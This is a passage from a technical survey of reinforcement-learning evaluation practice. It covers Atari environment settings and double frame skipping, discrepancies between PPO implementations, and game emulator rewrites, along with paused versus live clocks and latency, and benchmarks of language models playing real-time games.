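The cap on episode length matters most in games that a good agent can play almost forever. If the agent scores steadily for as long as it survives, a cap six times as long allows a score about six times as high. A cap is also necessary because some games can stall. According to the Farama Foundation, the player in Breakout must press the fire button to start the game and again after each lost life. Without a cap, an agent that never learns to do so would stay in the same episode indefinitely.

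The table compares the settings that Machado and colleagues used with those that a researcher gets today from the latest Atari environments, version 5, and Gymnasium's wrapper:

| Setting | Machado and colleagues | Version 5 with Gymnasium's wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| No-op start | Sticky actions instead | 1 to 30 frames |
| Sticky actions | 25% | 25% |
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Episode ends on a lost life | No | No, but optional |
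| Action set | All 18 | Only actions with an effect |
| Longest episode | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) |

The version 5 environments are supposed to follow the 2018 protocol, but in three of these rows they differ from it in ways that can change a score, so "standard Atari settings" is not an adequate description in a paper.

### Environment names and double skipping

Researchers select an Atari game by name, and the name determines the default frame skip and stickiness. The Farama Foundation lists these defaults, which follow the same pattern for each game. The last column shows the effect of a wrapper adding another skip of 4.

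| Name | Built-in skip | Sticky actions | Total skip with a wrapper's 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong-v0 | Random, 2 to 4 | 25% | 8 to 16 |
| PongDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 25% | 16 |
| PongNoFrameskip-v0 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Pong-v4 | Random, 2 to 4 | 0% | 8 to 16 |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0% | 16 |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% | 4 |
| ALE/Pong-v5 | 4 | 25% | 16 |

"Deterministic" in these names refers only to the frame skip. PongDeterministic-v0 still has sticky actions. Environments with plain v0 and v4 names draw a new skip at random for each decision, so the discount per second also varies. ALE still registers only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 schemes, but researchers can recreate the others by setting the options themselves.

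Switching from PongNoFrameskip-v4 to ALE/Pong-v5 turns on sticky actions and adds a built-in frame skip of 4. If the researcher's code still applies its own skip of 4, each action lasts 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second. At least one paper from 2026 reports agents that ran at an effective skip of 16.

Double skipping also breaks max-pooling. The wrapper combines the last two screens it receives, and these now come from frames 12 and 16. Both are even, so an object that the game draws only on odd frames never appears.

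The Farama Foundation's wrapper checks for this mistake. If it is set to skip frames, it stops with an error unless the underlying game's skip is 1. The wrapper's example creates ALE/Pong-v5 with the built-in skip set to 1. But the check covers only the underlying game, so it still passes if another wrapper in between already repeats each action four times. The check also can't catch a wrapper added afterwards, and it never runs if a project uses its own preprocessing code.

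An agent with a double skip still learns, so the error may show only in the logs. Three signs are useful:

- Episodes have too few decisions. A game that lasts 108,000 frames contains 27,000 decisions at a skip of 4 but only 6,750 at 16.
- Each decision earns too many points. The reward for one decision covers 16 frames of play, so at the same scoring rate it is four times as large.
- The training total is wrong. Fifty million decisions, which a paper would report as 200 million frames, are really 800 million.

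The first sign disappears if the cap counts decisions, because the longest episodes then have the expected number of decisions. A cap of 27,000 decisions allows 432,000 frames in this case, or two hours of play. The safest test is to take one step in the fully wrapped environment and check that the emulator's own frame counter has advanced by 4.

### Five implementations of the same algorithm

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) show the effect of such details in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. To test this assumption, they trained five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with the same settings and five runs per game, which took about 10,000 GPU hours.

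Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat the human reference score in about half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their low score rate to a misleading code example. The RLlib result remains unexplained.

The three better implementations looked equally good on average, but their scores differed significantly in nine games. One cause was the episode cap. Baselines used an older library, Gym, whose default cap was above 108,000 frames, while the other two used Gymnasium, which stops at exactly 108,000. Hundal and colleagues retrained Baselines with the same cap:

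| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, original cap | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
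| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The shorter cap removed the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. On Atlantis, the longer cap alone had more than doubled the score, which a reader could easily have credited to a better algorithm. It had lowered the scores on the other two games, possibly because it gives the agent time to lose more points in slow matches.

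Six games still differed. Hundal and colleagues switched off the implementations' limits on the size of each update and Baselines' averaging of updates across processes, and ruled out both as causes. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then suggested two other possible causes. One is how the code handles timeouts, where the cap rather than the game ends an episode. The other is value clipping, which limits how far the agent's value estimates can move in one update. Nobody has yet shown that these explain the remaining gaps.

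Some of those gaps may be noise. Testing 56 games separately at the usual 5% threshold would show differences in about three of them even if the implementations were identical. Chopper Command is the clear exception. Baselines scored about a sixth as much as the others on that game, and the odds of that happening by chance are a few in a billion. The evidence for the other five games is much weaker, and those differences would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for 56 tests.

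Implementation differences can also change a paper's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from a 2017 study of DDPG on Half-Cheetah, using a different implementation. Only the advice on batch size held up. The network that the original study found best performed about as well as another, and scaling the rewards made no clear difference. It is therefore safest to run both methods in the same codebase and change only the method under test.

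### Replacing the emulator

Emulators run on ordinary processors, which makes them slow compared with neural networks on graphics cards, so some researchers have rewritten the games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) presents versions of more than 45 Atari games that run entirely on a graphics card. Its 15 benchmark games reach at least a million steps per second, compared with at most 360,000 for the fastest emulator tested.

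JAXtari runs rebuilt versions of the games instead of the original code. Its developers recreated the movement, collisions and scoring from manuals, documentation and side-by-side play. They state that they cannot guarantee bit-level equivalence, so the same actions may not produce the same memory contents and screens. Timing, collisions and rare events may differ slightly, and the games use a different source of randomness. JAXtari also lacks the original console's mode and difficulty switches.

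Delfosse and colleagues aim instead for games that are equally hard to learn. They trained PPO on both versions of 15 games, with three runs of 10 million steps each, and found similar learning curves and final scores of the same order of magnitude. The same order of magnitude is a loose standard, since the change of cap that more than doubled the Atlantis score would also meet it. They also ran the tests without sticky actions and ended episodes when a life was lost, so the results don't show that the two versions agree under Machado's protocol. JAXtari is suitable for comparing agents trained in it, but its scores shouldn't be compared with published ALE scores.

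Rewriting the console rather than the games can meet a stricter standard of accuracy. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built two emulators that run the original game code and let researchers trace how each part of the machine affects the screen. One, called JAXTARI, is unrelated to JAXtari. They tested both against XITARI, the emulator DeepMind used for DQN, by giving each the same inputs and comparing all 128 bytes of memory and every pixel, frame by frame. They found no differences on any of the 64 games.

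However, the comparison covered only 30 frames of memory (half a second of play) and 60 frames of screen images (one second) after a standard start-up sequence. Matching every byte at the start of a game is much stronger evidence than similar learning curves, but the comparison would miss an error that appears only on a later level. A fuller test would replay a trained agent's recorded actions through whole episodes and report the first frame at which the two emulators differ.

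Such tests can also find errors in the reference. Maier and colleagues found that XITARI ignored its own random seed in one game and used the computer's clock instead, so the game's demo looked different on every run. The difference appeared only in the screen images, not in the memory comparison.

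## Deciding whether the game waits for the agent

An Atari emulator advances by whole frames, so Pong plays out the same way whether the computer takes a millisecond or a minute to process each one. Many modern games, however, can behave differently on faster or slower computers. Even if a game behaves the same at every speed, the researcher has to choose whether it pauses while the agent computes.

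### When the frame rate changes the physics

Games advance in one of two ways. With a fixed tick, every update covers the same amount of game time, and a slow computer takes longer to work through the updates. With a variable step, the game measures the time since it last drew a frame and moves everything by that amount. A ball travelling at 300 pixels a second then moves 5 pixels per frame at 60 frames a second, but 60 pixels per frame at 5 frames a second, so it can jump over a paddle 10 pixels thick without touching it. When a game's behaviour depends on its frame rate like this, it is called frame-rate coupling.

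Speeding up a game for training can put parts of it out of step with the agent. In Unity, a widely used game engine, physics runs at a fixed step in a function called FixedUpdate, while code in the function Update runs once per drawn frame. ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training agents, times the agent's decisions by FixedUpdate. According to Unity's *Package Limitations*, game behaviour that a developer has put in Update may therefore fall out of step with those decisions.

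A forum post, *Skips destination on low FPS, high TimeScale*, describes one such case. A developer was training an agent to walk to a destination using a plugin. During training, the game ran at 20 times normal speed while the frame rate fell to about 5 a second, so each drawn frame covered four seconds of game time. The agent often missed its destination and went off in a long straight line or spun in circles. The developer reproduced the fault without ML-Agents by setting the same speed and frame rate by hand, and fixed it by moving the movement code from Update to FixedUpdate. Before the fix, the agent was training in a game that behaved differently than it does at normal speed.

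The ML-Agents trainer alters the time settings by default, so a developer may not notice the change of speed. Setting the time scale to 1, the capture frame rate to 0 and the target frame rate to −1 prevents this, according to the note *mlagents learn commands time scale option does not affect time scale* in Unity's issue tracker.

A fixed tick does not remove the problem entirely. Godot, another engine, runs 60 physics ticks a second by default, according to Godot's *Troubleshooting physics issues*. If a researcher runs a Godot game at six times normal speed without changing that rate, each tick covers a tenth of a second of game time, as if the physics ran at 10 ticks a second. According to Godot's documentation, the same drop from 60 ticks to 10 would make a racing game's physics behave completely differently, with other collisions and less responsive controls. Raising the tick rate along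 with the speed avoids this but takes more processor time.

### Three ways to run the clock

Consider a shooter that runs at 35 ticks a second, so that each tick lasts 28.6 milliseconds, and an agent that needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action. A researcher can handle those 100 milliseconds in three ways:

| Protocol | What the game does | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | Stands still until the action is ready | The quality of the decisions |
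| Latency injection | Stands still, then runs ahead by 100 milliseconds before the action takes effect | Decision quality and measured computing time |
| Live clock | Keeps running, and receives the action whenever it is ready | Decision quality, computing time and any other delay on the computer |

The paused clock gives the same result on any computer but doesn't penalize a slow agent. Latency injection penalizes the agent for its computing time, and researchers can save the measured delays and replay them exactly. Only the live clock includes other delays, such as the operating system giving the processor to another program for 20 milliseconds, so a live-clock score depends on the computer that produced it.

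Latency injection often takes the form of tick conversion, which rounds the delay to whole ticks. In the version that Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, tested, the game repeats the previous action for

held ticks = ⌈delay ÷ tick length⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A delay of 100 milliseconds holds the previous action for three ticks, and any delay shorter than one tick counts as nothing.

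Both latency injection and the live clock need a rule for ticks when no new action is ready. The game can repeat the last action, so that a player who was turning left keeps turning, perhaps past the target, or it can apply no action, so that the player stops turning.

### What the theory says about acting late

The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, assumes that the situation does not change between the agent's observation and its action. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) found that when it does change, the order of steps inside the agent's loop matters. While it plays, a conventional learning agent observes, chooses an action, updates its estimates from the previous step, and only then acts. The paper's reactive agent acts before it updates. If the environment waits for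 the agent, the two learn the same policy in the same way.

With a live clock, their reaction times differ by roughly the length of an update. Suppose learning takes 500 milliseconds and an emergency arises at a random moment, probably during an update. The reactive agent finishes that update and responds after about 250 milliseconds on average. The conventional agent has to complete another update before it acts, so it takes about 750. Travnik and colleagues tested this on a robot arm moving towards an egg. Four people pressed a button to stop the arm, and the agent had to react to the button. Each step included 50 milliseconds of extra learning time. The conventional agent failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reactive one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

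Learning can also run in a separate process so that it doesn't delay actions. Parsaee, Shahriar and He (2025), in *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot*, did this over 100 runs on a robot arm, cutting the time between actions from 75–80 milliseconds to 40. The agents with the shorter interval scored clearly higher, even in a setting where they made fewer learning updates.

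Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put the delay into the model itself by giving the agent exactly one time step to choose. In both the paused and the real-time version, the next situation depends on the current situation sₜ and the action aₜ. The versions differ in what the agent knew when it chose:

- paused: aₜ depends on sₜ
- real time: aₜ depends on sₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁

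A real-time game is provably equivalent to a paused game in which each action takes effect one step late and the agent also observes the action already under way. The agent needs to know that action because the game continues while it decides. If a Pong agent has just sent "up", it has to allow for the paddle moving up during the frame in which it picks its next action.

Standard algorithms can therefore learn real-time games, though perhaps less well. Ramstedt and Pal found that SAC, the algorithm used in the robot-arm experiments on action intervals, did worse on real-time versions of simulated control tasks than on paused ones. They suggest that SAC has to learn from experience how its delay works, which the researcher already knows. Their redesigned algorithm, which has the delay built in, did better than SAC.

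Many networks need more than one tick. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, extend the model with a delay of *d* steps and a default policy, which controls the game when the agent has no action ready. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, work out what this costs. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a perfect player who acts on every step without delay, and split it into three parts:

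regret = learning + inaction + delay

The learning part of the loss occurs even when the game waits for the agent, since any agent makes mistakes while it explores. The inaction part comes from steps that the default policy controls. If a network takes 100 milliseconds to choose an action and the game runs at 60 frames a second, the agent acts on one frame in six and the default policy handles the other five. In the worst case, the inaction loss continues at the same rate forever, however much the agent learns.

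The delay part comes from acting on old information. Riemer and colleagues show that in the worst case the loss per decision grows in proportion to

1 − pⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps that pass during the computation and *p* measures how predictable the game is. Precisely, *p* is the probability of the most likely next situation at the least predictable moment in the game. In a deterministic game *p* is 1 and the delay costs nothing, because the agent can work out where everything will be. If *p* is 0.95, a delay of six steps gives 0.26.

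### Keeping a slow network acting on every frame

Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction part by running several copies of the network at once, with staggered start times. In the example above, six copies start a sixtieth of a second apart. Each still takes 100 milliseconds, but one finishes on every frame, so the agent always has a new action ready. Without the staggering, all six would finish together and five of their actions would go unused. To keep the spacing even, each copy waits until the longest computing time seen so far has passed before it acts.

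They tested the method with DQN on Game Boy and Atari games, using networks with between 1 million and 1 billion parameters. The games ran at their normal speed, and the agent did nothing when it had no action ready. In Tetris, agents with a single copy of the network did no better than random play at 1 million parameters and above, while staggered agents scored much higher. In Pokémon Blue, which lets players take their time, staggered agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught Pokémon faster.

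Staggering doesn't make the information newer, so the delay part remains. Large networks still beat the human reference score in the Atari game Krull, whose events are predictable, but they struggled to stay at human level in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably. Anokin and colleagues reduce the delay inside the network by adding shortcuts that let recent observations reach the output through fewer layers, while older ones go through the whole network. If each of six layers takes one game step, the newest usable observation is then one step old instead of six. In the example with *p* at 0.95, this lowers the worst-case term from 0.26 to 0.05.

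Staggering makes comparisons harder because it depends on hardware. The number of copies grows roughly in proportion to the computing time, and Riemer and colleagues gave each copy its own processor core, using several machines for agents that needed more than 40 cores. Two teams could run the same network in the same live game and get very different scores because one had more cores.

### Splitting a live-clock loss into time and quality

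When an agent does worse in a game that doesn't wait for it, its decisions may be arriving too late, or the decisions themselves may be worse. Shin and colleagues separate these two causes in ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter Doom that runs at 35 ticks a second. In their main scene, the player has 26 bullets and at most a minute to shoot approaching enemies. The score is hit accuracy, the share of shots that hit.

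A script called the teacher reads the enemies' exact coordinates, turns towards the nearest and fires when the aim is close enough. The learned agent is a small network that imitates the teacher. It reads a short text description of the scene and usually decides in about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Shin and colleagues then added a control: a teacher that has to wait as long as the learned agent does. Before each decision, it sends a request to the learned agent's server, waits for the answer, throws it away and acts on its own rules. This gives

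time component = teacher's accuracy − waiting teacher's accuracy

quality component = waiting teacher's accuracy − learned agent's accuracy

They ran three studies on a Windows computer and repeated the largest on a Linux computer with the same seeds. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the differences come from unrounded values.

| Study | Distinct games | Teacher | Waiting teacher | Learned agent | Time | Quality |
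|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, original | 18 | 95.5 | 86.8 | 80.0 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Windows, with retraining | 18 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 78.7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Windows, new games | 56 | 94.3 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Linux, same seeds | 56 | about 94 | about 94 | 88.6 | −0.1 | 5.6 |

On the Windows computer, time and quality lowered the score by about the same amount. On Linux, the loss from time disappeared, while the loss from quality stayed at 5.6 points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.5). Changing the computer alone raised the same learned agent's score by seven points.

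On the Windows computer, the agents that waited for a server or were learned skipped 7.3–8.5% of ticks, which means they didn't read a new state on those ticks. On Linux they skipped less than 0.1%. The game repeats the last action on a skipped tick, so a player who is turning to aim turns too far. This scene is very sensitive to such repeats, and when Shin and colleagues made the learned agent hold each action for two extra ticks, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 28.3%. They did not find out why agents skipped so many ticks on Windows. In some earlier test runs there, even the teacher without any added wait skipped 6–15%, although the processor was mostly idle.

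The quality component probably comes from imitation, so a faster network would not have reduced it. The learned agent trained on situations the teacher had reached and chose the teacher's action in 98.4% of them. Its small errors led it into situations the teacher never met, where agreement fell to 88.8%. Retraining it on those situations, labelled with the teacher's actions, raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Windows and 3.1 on Linux. Extra training on the same number of examples from the teacher's own games produced an agent 7.6 points worse than the retrained one, so the gain did not come from more data alone.

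The split is only valid if the waiting teacher and the learned agent suffer similar delays. In the original study, the ratio of their skipped ticks fell outside the accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25 in two of five pairs. Shin and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the Linux computer, making every agent follow the same list of delays, recorded earlier on Windows. On 100 new games the quality component was 5.8 points, close to the other estimates. The time component was 9.8, but here it measures the loss caused by the chosen delays, not by the Linux computer. When they repeated the test in a second session, 498 of 500 episodes were identical. Live play can therefore be reproducible if the researcher controls the delays and the computer adds almost none of its own.

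These sizes apply to one scene. In another, where the player runs down a corridor and earns points for progress, waiting did not hurt the teacher's score on Linux. On Windows the waiting teacher scored 12 points more than the ordinary one, though that could be chance. Repeating a turn ruins the player's aim, but a step forward still earns progress when it is repeated.

### Why tick conversion missed the loss

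Shin and colleagues also gave the teacher fixed delays under tick conversion:

| Added delay (milliseconds) | Held ticks | Hit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 or 20 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 30 or 50 | 1 | 87.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 44.4% |
| 200 | 6 | 16.1% |
| 500 | 17 | 0% |

The accuracy falls in steps because the rule counts only whole ticks. Nine in ten of the learned agent's decisions take less than 16 milliseconds, which puts them in the top row, so tick conversion gave the agent an accuracy of 98.6%. On the same 18 games with a live clock, its accuracy was 83.8%, which is 14.8 points lower (95% interval 10.6 to 19.4). The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap of 10 points or more would rule out tick conversion as evidence about real-time play.

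Part of the gap probably comes from a lag in live play that the rounding rule omits. When Shin and colleagues rebuilt live play inside a paused engine, they could reproduce most of the recorded games only by letting each action take effect one tick after the next observation. Tick conversion instead applies a fast decision immediately. Omitting a lag of a tick or two would matter much less for a model that thinks for several seconds than for an agent that decides within a tick, because the lag is longer than that agent's whole computing time.

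### Repeated games and crowded computers

The teacher played only 103 different games across 200 seeds. One game came up for 98 of the seeds, and each of the other 102 seeds gave a unique game. The teacher is a fixed script, so it plays identically whenever two seeds set up the game identically.

The game a seed produces also depends on the computer. In the corridor scene, 200 seeds gave 94 distinct games on Windows and 200 on Linux. Shin and colleagues attributed the difference to the installation on each computer but didn't trace it further. Publishing a list of seeds therefore doesn't guarantee that another team will test on the same games.

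Averaging over the 200 seeds would give a single game 49% of the weight. It would also make the result look too certain, since 98 copies of one game carry no more information than one. Shin and colleagues grouped seeds that produced the same teacher game and calculated all their intervals over the groups, so their tables list 18 or 56 games for 30 or 100 seeds.

Running several evaluations at once is a common way to save time, so Shin and colleagues tested whether it changed the results. They ran three copies of the waiting teacher on the Windows computer, each with its own processor cores and its own server. To pass, each copy had to hit 86.2–89.2% of its shots and skip 5.5–12.1% of ticks, limits set by five earlier runs done one at a time. All three copies failed, hitting 53–58% of their shots and skipping about 83% of ticks. Shin and colleagues did not separate the effect of running three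 at once from that of tying each copy to its own cores, and they ran the remaining Doom evaluations one at a time.

The same problem appeared on the Linux computer, which had been reliable with one run at a time. In a simulated conveyor-belt task, the agent had 400 milliseconds to judge each part. With an added delay of 340 milliseconds, it was late for 7.3% of the parts when four simulations ran together and 0.2% when one ran at a time. The median response time would have hidden the problem, because it was only 3.7 milliseconds with four simulations running, while the slowest 1% of responses took 67 milliseconds or more. When one simulation ran alone, the slowest 1% took about 4 milliseconds or more.

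### Playing Atari with a camera and a joystick

A robot that plays on a real screen cannot pause the game. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built one for less than $1,000. A small computer runs ALE at 60 frames a second and shows the game on a five-inch screen. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick. Markers similar to QR codes around the game image let the agent locate the image and detect when it has earned a reward.

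Javed and colleagues measured the delay by displaying a marker that stood for a joystick action and timing how long the robot took to produce the matching electrical signal. Averaged over 30 trials, most changes of action took about 165 milliseconds, which equals ten frames of the game and is close to a human reaction time. Some took as little as 123 milliseconds. These times exclude the neural network's computation.

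The agent uses a variant of DQN that acts before it learns, as Travnik and colleagues proposed, and also receives a summary of its recent actions. It picks a new action 15 times a second, the usual rate for Atari. It learned to play Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo from scratch, with four or five 5.5-hour runs per game. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The results are not comparable with published ALE scores because they are average rewards per time step, and the markers can only signal a reward of 1, 0 or −1.

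Javed and colleagues then moved trained agents to a second robot of the same design, and the agents performed worse in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In a test on two games, performance improved again when the agent continued learning on the second robot. Two robots built from the same parts list differ enough to change a score, so even a full description of the hardware does not make such a result exactly repeatable.

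### Checks before trusting a live-clock result

- Does the game behave the same at every speed? Record a sequence of actions, replay it at normal speed and at training speed, and compare the game states tick by tick. This catches frame-rate coupling before any training starts.
- What happens when no action is ready? The paper should state whether the game repeats the last action or does nothing, and how many ticks this affected. An agent that skips 8% of ticks is playing a different game from one that skips 0.1%.
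- How slow are the slowest decisions? Report the 99th percentile as well as the median, measured from observation to action so that it includes communication with any server.
- How much does waiting alone cost? Give a scripted player the learned agent's delays, as Shin and colleagues did. If no good script exists, replay the agent's own recorded delays with different lengths and see how fast its score falls.
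- Can the computer run several games at once? Compare scores and skipped ticks with those of a single run, and keep to one run at a time if they differ.
- How many different games did the seeds produce? Play them with a deterministic script and count the distinct games on each computer separately.
- Did the agents take turns? The same learned agent hit 80.0% of its shots in one session and 83.8% in another, on the same 18 games and the same computer. That gap is as large as the gain from retraining, so researchers should alternate the agents within each session and repeat the comparison in several.
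- Does the ranking hold on a second computer? The absolute scores will probably change. If the order changes too, the paper should name the computer along with the winner.

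## Timing language and vision models that think for seconds

Shin and colleagues' Doom agent chose an action in about 2 milliseconds, and it still scored lower with a live clock. Large language models are thousands of times slower. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 19 seconds per response for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort. In Tetris, the slowest 5% of its responses took 86 seconds or more. Doom advances 665 ticks in 19 seconds. With delays this long, the choice between a paused and a live clock can decide which of two models wins.

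### How the clock changes the winner

A live test cannot rank models if they all fail. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of 12 games, every model scored 0 on StarCraft II when the game ran in real time at the hard level. Pan and colleagues give partial credit in RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures the furthest point the agent reached towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. Models read a text description of the game, and the previous command stays in force while they compute, so Mario keeps running until the next command arrives.

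Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a "decision model" that answers in about half a second by scoring a list of options instead of writing text. Each model played ten test tasks in each of six games, and the table shows averages across the games.

| Clock | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Live, 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Live, twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

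GPT-6.1 Sol won five of the six games with a paused clock but achieved almost nothing with a live one, where its Snake score amounts to one piece of food in ten tasks. Speeding up the game hardly lowered its scores further because they were already so low.

Answering quickly doesn't guarantee a high score either. Two decision models with 4 billion parameters each answered in under 0.3 seconds, but one averaged 12.2 and the other 7.4. The best live score, 16.6, came from a larger model that took 0.8 seconds. A score from a paused game therefore measures how well a model chooses when the game waits for its answer, but it doesn't predict how models will rank when the game keeps running.

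### Response latency and action age

A model's answer may also have to wait before the game can use it. Pan and colleagues therefore measure two delays:

response latency = time the response arrives − time of the observation

action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

One of their examples comes from Snake, where the snake moves 1.5 times a second, so a tick lasts 667 milliseconds. The agent saw the board at tick 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment. Its response took 824 milliseconds. If the observation fell exactly on the tick, then

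- at 667 milliseconds (tick 202), the snake moved down, as before
- at 824 milliseconds, the response arrived
- at 1,333 milliseconds (tick 203), the snake turned left and hit a deadly decoy

The response latency was 824 milliseconds and the action age was 1,333 milliseconds. A model that answered in 700 milliseconds would also have died, because its command would still have waited for tick 203, but one that answered in 650 would have turned in time. A small gain in speed can therefore save the game or make no difference, depending on whether the command arrives in time for an earlier tick.

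The way a game accepts commands can also hide latency. In the benchmark's version of Flappy Bird, the model picks one of eight flapping schedules, and that schedule continues until the next answer arrives. Jev scored 7.1 with a live clock and 6.9 with a paused one.

### How much of the failure is slowness

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, tried to separate slowness from other weaknesses. They had coding agents write 100 short visual games, plus a second version of each that sets the same task without requiring the player to act in real time. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard that keeps moving. Each game can run live, in slow motion or with a paused clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning effort, passed the following shares at the hardest of five difficulty levels:

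| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Live | 9% |
| Live, with permission to write code | 31% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Version without the real-time requirement | 66% |
| Paused | 75% |

Most of the failures came from slowness, but the quarter of games that the model failed with a paused clock must have been hard for other reasons. With the game slowed 64 times, a ten-second decision uses only 0.16 seconds of game time, yet the pass rate was still 18 percentage points lower than with the clock paused. Raising the reasoning effort from low to very high lifted the pass rate from 58% to 66% on the versions without the real-time requirement, but only from 8% to 9% on the live games.

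Aggarwal and Welleck had other agents check each game for shortcuts, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, and send it back for repair if they found one. The 9% therefore comes from games in which a slow player is bound to struggle, and doesn't describe games in general.

How much slowness costs also depends on what a game does to a player who stands still. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, sorted 120 browser games by this property to make a benchmark called AFK-Bench, short for "away from keyboard". A script stopped sending actions for 60 seconds and recorded what happened:

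- In 40 hostile games, the idle player lost health, a life or the attempt. A spaceship that doesn't dodge is destroyed within seconds.
- In 40 benign games, the world kept moving but did the player no harm, as in a truck race.
- In 40 turn-based games, nothing happened.

GPT-6.1 Sol played through VISTA, an existing program that connects a model to a game and sends at most one action per model call. When the clock ran, the model's success rate on hostile games fell from 56.7% to 16.7%. Over all 120 games it fell from 56.1% to 38.3%, so the average drop in the other two groups was only about 7 points. Two benchmarks with different shares of hostile games could therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

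### When the live score is higher

Models can appear to do better when the game keeps running while they compute. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Its main protocol pauses the game while the model computes and allows 100 actions per task. The best model completed 21% of the tasks, and a human beginner under the same limit completed 55%.

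The live variant, GameWorld-RT, keeps the limit of 100 actions. Ouyang and colleagues ran it with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, each with two kinds of controls. All four combinations completed about 3 percentage points more tasks than with a paused clock. This gain is larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, a standard deviation of about 1 point.

The likely reason is that a live task lasts much longer. The larger model took about 6.2 seconds per action, so 100 actions covered more than ten minutes of play. With a paused clock, each action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions cover less than a minute. The extra time makes a task easier if the game progresses on its own or if players can try again after failing. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores. To measure how much latency hurts performance, a benchmark has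 to give both versions the same amount of game time.

### Fewer actions or worse ones

A slow model takes fewer actions in the same game time, and each action responds to older information. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the reduction in actions in some of its 12 new games for models that play from screen images. Its main results use a paused clock, but it also tested four models with latency injection, using each model's computing time as the delay. GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per decision, and the other three models needed 4 to 7.

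In SoloCraft, the player collects, prepares and delivers goods before time runs out. Each cell shows the paused result, then the result with latency injection, averaged over five episodes.

| Model | Actions per episode | Score per action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 → 8 | 0.0059 → 0.0065 | 0.252 → 0.052 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 → 17 | 0.0053 → 0.0047 | 0.228 → 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 → 19 | 0.0029 → 0.0038 | 0.124 → 0.072 |
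| GPT-5.4 | 43 → 28 | 0.0020 → 0.0014 | 0.084 → 0.040 |

GPT-5.5 still had the highest score per action, but it had time for only 8 actions, so it fell from first place to third. The score per action barely changed, because a crate of goods doesn't move while the model thinks. In MonsterShoot, where the targets do move, GPT-5.5's score dropped from 0.464 to 0.056, and it fell from first place to last.

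GPT-5.5 kept its lead in two other tests, LastStand and MidlineClash. In LastStand, floor tiles fall away and the best plan is to stand on a safe tile and hardly move. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored higher there with the delay than without it, although five episodes are too few to rule out chance. MidlineClash is a delivery race between two players. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 in all ten games with a paused clock, but with latency injection it won five, lost three and drew two. Lin and colleagues attribute the narrower margin to both players having the same delay, but GPT-5.5's delay was at least twice as long as its opponent's. Five wins and three losses are also weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is still the better player.

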